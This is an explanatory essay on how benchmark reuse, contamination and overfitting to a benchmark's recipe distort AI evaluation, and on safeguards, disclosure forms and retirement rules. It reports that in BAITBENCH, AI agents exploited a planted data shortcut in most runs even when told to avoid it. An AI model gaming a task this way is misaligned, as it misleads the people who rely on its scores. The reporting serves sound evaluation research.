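Researchers have long used the same test sets to choose between models, which in theory should favour models that happen to suit those items. The effect has usually been small. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by their original methods. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but mostly because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones, and the models kept their ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

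Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested repeated use of a validation set by AI research agents. On each of eight datasets, a Claude agent trained model after model and saw only each model's validation score. Scores on a hidden set closely tracked the validation scores throughout. The researchers then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent matched the first agent's result to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A strategy that fits into so few tokens can't contain much information about individual validation items.

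The mathematics behind this is simple. Suppose a search can end in at most M different models, and the validation set has n items. With probability 1 − δ, the validation score of the chosen model differs from its true score by at most

√(ln(2M / δ) / (2n))

M is inside a logarithm, so extra choices add little to the margin of error. In an example from Bertran and colleagues with 5,000 items and 50 attempts, the agent learns only whether each attempt beat the previous best. About 14 million different histories could lead to the seventh improvement, but the margin of error at that point is 4.7 points.

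The "true score" in this formula is the average over all items from the same source. The formula therefore supports conclusions about how a model would score on the recipe's other items, but not about whether it has the skill the recipe is meant to test. Bertran and colleagues drew their training, validation and hidden data from the same distribution, so their hidden sets could not expose a shortcut common to all the data. Fresh items from the same recipe have the same limitation.

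Training on the recipe also gives a model far more information than selection does. Choosing the best of 1,000 models conveys at most about 10 bits about the test set, because log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. Training on a hundred thousand new baker problems can teach a model every regularity in the recipe.

In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in the public data of each of three machine learning tasks and left it out of a hidden test set. In one task, an agent could look up earlier values for the same user instead of predicting new ones, but the hidden set contained only new users. According to language-model judges, agents exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of all runs and in 82.5% of runs on this task. Telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only about 6 points. The reassuring results on reuse therefore depend on the data having no easy shortcut, and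 a benchmark's recipe may well introduce one.

Selecting the best score can still distort a ranking when scores are noisy and some developers get more attempts than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few providers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. If ten equally good versions have scores with a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be almost 8 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen version on fresh items removes this error, but not overfitting to the benchmark's recipe.

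### When a benchmark is spent

The case for giving up on a benchmark doesn't require proof that anyone gamed it. Once a recipe is public and cheap to run, a high score could come from skill or from training on data made with the recipe, and developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell which. For example, an evaluator who looked only at LIFT-Bench scores would conclude that the small Qwen model trained on that benchmark's recipe follows instructions about as well as Claude Fable 5.

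A failure still carries some information after a model has trained on the recipe. Suppose that models with a skill pass a test 90% of the time, and that models without it pass 20% of the time before training on the recipe and 80% afterwards (these numbers are invented). A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the skill by 4.5 before the training, but by only 1.1 afterwards. A failure divides the odds by 8 before the training and still halves them afterwards. The benchmark can therefore still serve as a regression check. If a model trained on the recipe once did well and now does badly, something has probably gone wrong.

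But a benchmark loses its value only for some models. The scores of models that predate its recipe are as informative as before. A developer can also use the benchmark to compare two training runs that used the same recipe data and differ in something else, though the result needs a held-out test before anyone applies it to the wider skill.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much evidence is enough depends on what the score is for. For rankings, it also depends somewhat on how the leaderboard combines its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 13 tasks if the leaderboard averaged raw scores, and 22 if it averaged the share of rivals that a model beats on each task. The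 calculation assumes that training on one task leaves scores on the others unchanged. That may not hold for tasks that share a recipe, since practice with MMLU's format could raise scores in all 57 of its subjects at once.

Claims about a model's skill need a comparison with results from outside the recipe, which benchmark papers often lack. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2% of articles compared their benchmark with others for similar skills, and only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

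For a reward model, the most direct evidence is a human vote, like PPE's, on the chatbots it helps to train.

Safety decisions need the strictest standard, because a pass on familiar scenarios can give false reassurance. If releasing a faulty model would be 100 times as bad as holding back a sound one, a developer should release a model only if the chance of a fault is below about 1%. In the earlier invented example, a model that passed had a 10% chance of being faulty even before anyone trained on the evaluation's scenarios, so a pass alone would not have justified release. Train-before-test does not help here, because it would change the behaviour the developer needs to measure.

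| Use of the score | Evidence that is enough | Error that costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The same order on held-out recipes. If the user plans to adapt the model, every candidate should get the same practice first. | Choosing the better-practised model over the abler one, especially if switching later is expensive. For near-ties, either error is cheap. |
| Claiming a skill | A clear transferred gain across several held-out generators, and good results on real tasks | Claiming a skill that the model lacks, because other people will rely on the claim. Excess caution costs only further testing. |
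| Choosing a reward model | A small training run with each candidate, followed by human comparison of the resulting models on the intended kind of prompt | Accepting a reward model that rewards style, because training on its scores spreads the fault to another model. Rejecting a good one wastes a trial. |
| Clearing a safety concern | Very low failure rates in many kinds of scenario that nobody used for training or for choosing between versions, with checks on whether the model recognises tests. A pass on practised scenarios adds little, and a failure should stop the release until someone explains it. | Releasing a faulty model, usually by a wide margin |

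## Choosing what to publish, when to refresh and what to report

People who use a score can gather this evidence only if someone has built a held-out recipe, kept some test items back and asked developers what they trained on. Most of that work falls to the benchmark's maintainer. It is easiest before the first release, because a maintainer can publish a withheld file later but can't take back a published one.

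### What to open and what to keep back

A maintainer can decide about each part of the recipe separately.

| Part | What openness buys | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Outsiders can rerun the test and find faulty questions | Copies end up in training data |
| Answers | Outsiders can check the key | Models can memorise the answers |
| Generator code | Others can reproduce and extend the benchmark | Anyone can make unlimited training data with it |
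| Instructions and templates | Readers can spot clues, such as a spare number that never moves | Anyone can rebuild the generator with a little work |
| Prompt source | Readers can see which topics the test covers | Developers can train on the rest of the source |
| Grader | Everyone scores responses the same way, and outsiders can find loopholes | Developers get a ready-made reward, including its mistakes |

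The best reason to publish items and answers is that outsiders find mistakes in them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench problems, each reviewed by three experts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned.

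Faulty items can hide real differences between models. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a corrected version cited in *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026).

Quality filtering can also make benchmark items published in plain text more likely to end up in training data. Developers usually filter web pages before training, and *Gaperon* (2025) found that the filters that make training most efficient also tend to rank benchmark questions highly. When a developer keeps the top 5% of pages ranked by one such filter, a leaked question becomes about 20 times more likely to turn up in training. OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files, which at least keeps them out of ordinary web crawls.

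*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, withholds only the live test sentences and their scoring notes. It publishes the method, the results and some examples, and its makers point out that another team could therefore build a comparable set. A developer could do the same to make training data, so withholding the items protects them but not the recipe.

Hiding the instructions as well would add limited protection, because once a few dozen items are public, a developer can show them to a language model and ask for thousands more like them. For most benchmarks, it makes more sense to publish the main recipe in full, with sample items, and keep the live items and one complete held-out recipe private. The maintainer can also score a sample of responses with a second, private grader. If the two graders disagree more about new models than about old ones, the new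 models may have learned the public grader's quirks.

### What each safeguard protects

Most safeguards in common use protect test items and do nothing about recipe overfitting.

| Safeguard | Against item contamination | Against recipe overfitting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Helps if developers filter for it | No | Copies often lose the string |
| Licence that restricts or discourages training use | Helps a little | No | Copies spread anyway |
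| Private test set | Works until it leaks | Only if it comes from a different recipe | Outsiders can't check it |
| Dated refresh | Works for models trained before the refresh | Not if the recipe stays the same | Scores from different dates may not be comparable |
| Rewritten items | Helps if models memorised the wording | Only for the features that change | Rewriting can change the difficulty |
| Renewable human data, such as PPE's votes | Works while the data are new | Helps as people's requests change | It is slow and expensive |
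| Official training split and separately built test split | Gives developers an alternative to the test items | Helps as far as the two recipes differ | Developers can still copy the test's recipe |

Canary strings became popular with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Its makers wanted every test file and every discussion of the tests to include the same hexadecimal string, so that developers could find those pages and remove them from training data. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string, so pages containing it were probably in their training data. Those pages may not have been test files, since blog posts about evaluation also contain the string. Google instead filters out text that includes benchmark questions. This catches copies without the string but can miss marked pages that don't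 quote a question, so using both methods would be safer.

Licences also offer limited protection. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, takes its 731 public tasks only from projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* describes this as a "legal deterrent" against training use. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the benchmark, argues that the licences do not keep public code out of training data, because the code also spreads through forks, mirrors and copies inside other projects. A licence on existing items also does little to stop someone from writing new ones by the same method.

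An official training split works best when the test comes from someone else, or at least from a different method. IFBench partly does this by using separate constraints for training, whereas LIFT builds both splits with one pipeline.

### How ARC's private puzzles lost some of their value

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how a private set can fail without leaking. In the first two versions, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The maintainers base official scores on hidden puzzles.

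Their paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that leading models got around this protection by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most hidden puzzles would resemble something in the training data. The maintainers believe this has happened, whether or not developers intended it.

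As evidence, they report that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the grids' numbers by the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. That is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it could have learned the colours from public puzzles and discussions of them. The 2025 competition is a clearer example of training on new puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that the winning team relied heavily on synthetic data and had the contest's highest score on the fully private set, 24%. They don't say how much of that score came from the synthetic data.

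Comparing public and hidden scores can't reveal overfitting to a benchmark's recipe when both sets follow that recipe, as they do in ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% on hidden ones. The paper reasonably takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting to the public set.

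*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that private tests must differ in kind from any public examples. This third version of the benchmark replaces the earlier grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The drop from AI scores on the earlier puzzles doesn't measure overfitting to them, because the games also require exploration and planning.

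### Refreshing the items or the recipe

Refreshing a benchmark with dated items keeps its questions newer than the models' training data. LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources, and LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training. Both work well against memorisation, but fresh items can't reveal or fix overfitting to the benchmark's recipe.

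Zhou and colleagues present their automatic pipeline for business tasks as an answer to contamination. The pipeline can replace exposed tasks with new ones, but these still come from the same recipe, even though the second release covers new fields such as healthcare and law. Because the fields changed, a difference in scores between the releases could also come from the subject matter.

Rewriting tasks changes more of a model's input. When Wang and colleagues reworded chip-design tasks, the accuracy of CodeV, a model fine-tuned for chip design, fell by 9.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, and Llama's rose by up to 6.1%. CodeV may have depended on the original wording, but the reworded tasks keep the same circuits and tests, so they can't show whether it learned other patterns from its training data.

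A maintainer needs to refresh items and recipes for different reasons. If models do better on published items than on unpublished ones from the same recipe, new items should fix the problem. If their gains don't carry over to the held-out recipe, the next version needs a new generator, new templates or a new kind of error, and preferably all three.

### Objections to private and changing tests

Critics of private tests argue that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them, and SWE-Bench Pro supports that argument. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a human review judged 34.1% broken. Outsiders can't check the 276 commercial tasks in the same way, because those come from the private code of 18 startups.

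Independent reviewers could inspect the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the items' error rate. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with its audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner subset. Cruz and Aji go further and suggest a sealed exam. Before scoring, the organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They would collect the models before revealing even the types of task, run them all the same way and release everything afterwards. Nobody has tried the full procedure yet. A hash would show that the organisers hadn't changed the test, but they could still have shared it with a favoured developer.

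Testing a commercial model can also reveal the benchmark, because the model's developer receives the prompts, as happened with GSM1k. ARC's maintainers therefore keep two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. They accept some risk of leaks from the "semi-private" set, which has been run on commercial models, and reserve the fully private set for final competition scoring. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a related benchmark, runs submitted code where its private tasks are stored and never sends the tasks out. A company that won't hand over its model can't be tested this way. Cruz and Aji recommend labelling that company's results as a lower grade of evidence, which is better than excluding them.

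The most serious objection to rotating generators is that scores from different versions can no longer be compared directly. *Continual-ARC* avoids this problem by freezing its private set. A benchmark that must change can instead include anchor items, which appear in both the old and new versions. Suppose an old model scored 70% on the anchors, and a new model scores 76% on them and 68% on the new items. The new items seem to be 8 points harder, so the new model's 68% isn't evidence that it is worse than the old model.

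This reasoning fails if the anchors have leaked or the new model has trained on the old recipe, since either could inflate its 76%. The maintainer can check by running the old model on the new items. A score of about 62% would confirm they are harder, while 69% would mean they are barely harder and the new model's anchor score is suspect. Reference models should have downloadable weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. With 200 anchors, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so in practice a comparison needs more anchors or several reference models.

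Bean and colleagues recommend reporting results on both versions whenever a benchmark builds on an older one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, does so for six models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
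| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

No single correction would convert scores on the old version into scores on the new one, and SWE-2 drops from third place to last. Some models may have been better adapted to the old version. But the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, and larger tasks may separate strong models from weaker ones. Cognition also widened the range of tasks and raised its grading standards. Testing each change separately on a small trial set would have shown which ones mattered.

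### A disclosure form for developers

A developer's statement that it decontaminated its data doesn't show whether it reused a benchmark's recipe. Nvidia's pipeline for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for example, classes "style overlap" with a benchmark as harmless. Leaderboard maintainers therefore have to ask about recipes directly. The form below describes an invented model, Heron 8B, which its developer tested on the baker benchmark.

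| Question | Answer for Heron 8B (invented) |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark and version does the score come from? | Baker benchmark, version 1: 85% |
| Did training use any part of its recipe? | Yes. We used the instructions, template and labelling rule, with a new list of jobs. |
| How much data, and at what stage? | 40,000 problems, in reinforcement learning |
| Which generators and judges did you use? | Alder 70B wrote the problems. It also wrote the benchmark's items. A program marked the answers. |
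| What don't you know about your sources? | We don't know whether Alder 70B trained on the benchmark. |
| What did your overlap search remove? | Problems that shared eight consecutive words with a test item. We kept problems that shared only the template. |
| What were the scores before and after this training? | Original items: 60% and 85%. Fresh items: 60% and 82%. Held-out recipe: 55% and 61%. |
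| Who made the held-out items, and how did the gain vary? | Two groups of teachers and three unrelated models. The gains were 14, 9, 5, 2 and 0 points. |
| How many versions did you test before release? | 12 on the benchmark, one on the held-out recipe |

A buyer can learn much more from this form than from the 85%. Heron should do well on problems in the baker style, but its gain on the held-out recipe is small and uneven. The shared generator may explain part of the difference.

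Developers will avoid the form if honest answers count against them and blank ones don't. RewardBench had this problem when it flagged only the models with known training data. A leaderboard should show "recipe use not disclosed" beside the score whenever a developer leaves the question blank. It can then rank models with a held-out score separately, so that developers benefit from disclosing.

### When to retire a benchmark

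A maintainer should write the retirement rule before seeing the scores it will apply to. A workable version is to stop ranking new models on a benchmark when either of these conditions holds:

1. In two successive rounds of testing, the leading models' gains on fresh items come with no clear gain on the held-out recipe.
2. The leading scores are within the margin of error of the highest score that the sound items allow.

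If nobody can run a held-out test, the maintainer should also retire the benchmark once most leading entries leave the question about recipe use blank. If the only problem is leaked or faulty items, the maintainer should replace them and rescore the models instead. High scores on public items don't justify retiring the benchmark if private items remain. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), for instance, reports near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games and treats them as saturation of the public set only.

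SWE-bench Verified came close to meeting the second condition. Of the 138 problems audited, 59.4% had faults. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results in February 2026. Every model OpenAI checked could also recall details of some problems or their solutions, so part of the remaining progress could have come from memory.

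OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is more than the roughly 70% of tasks that OpenAI later judged sound. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either because the tests were too weak or because the models guessed or remembered requirements that the task left out. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks took tests that programmers had written to check one particular change in a software project's history, and many of these tests rejected other correct solutions. A replacement needs to change the part of the recipe that failed, as well as the tasks.
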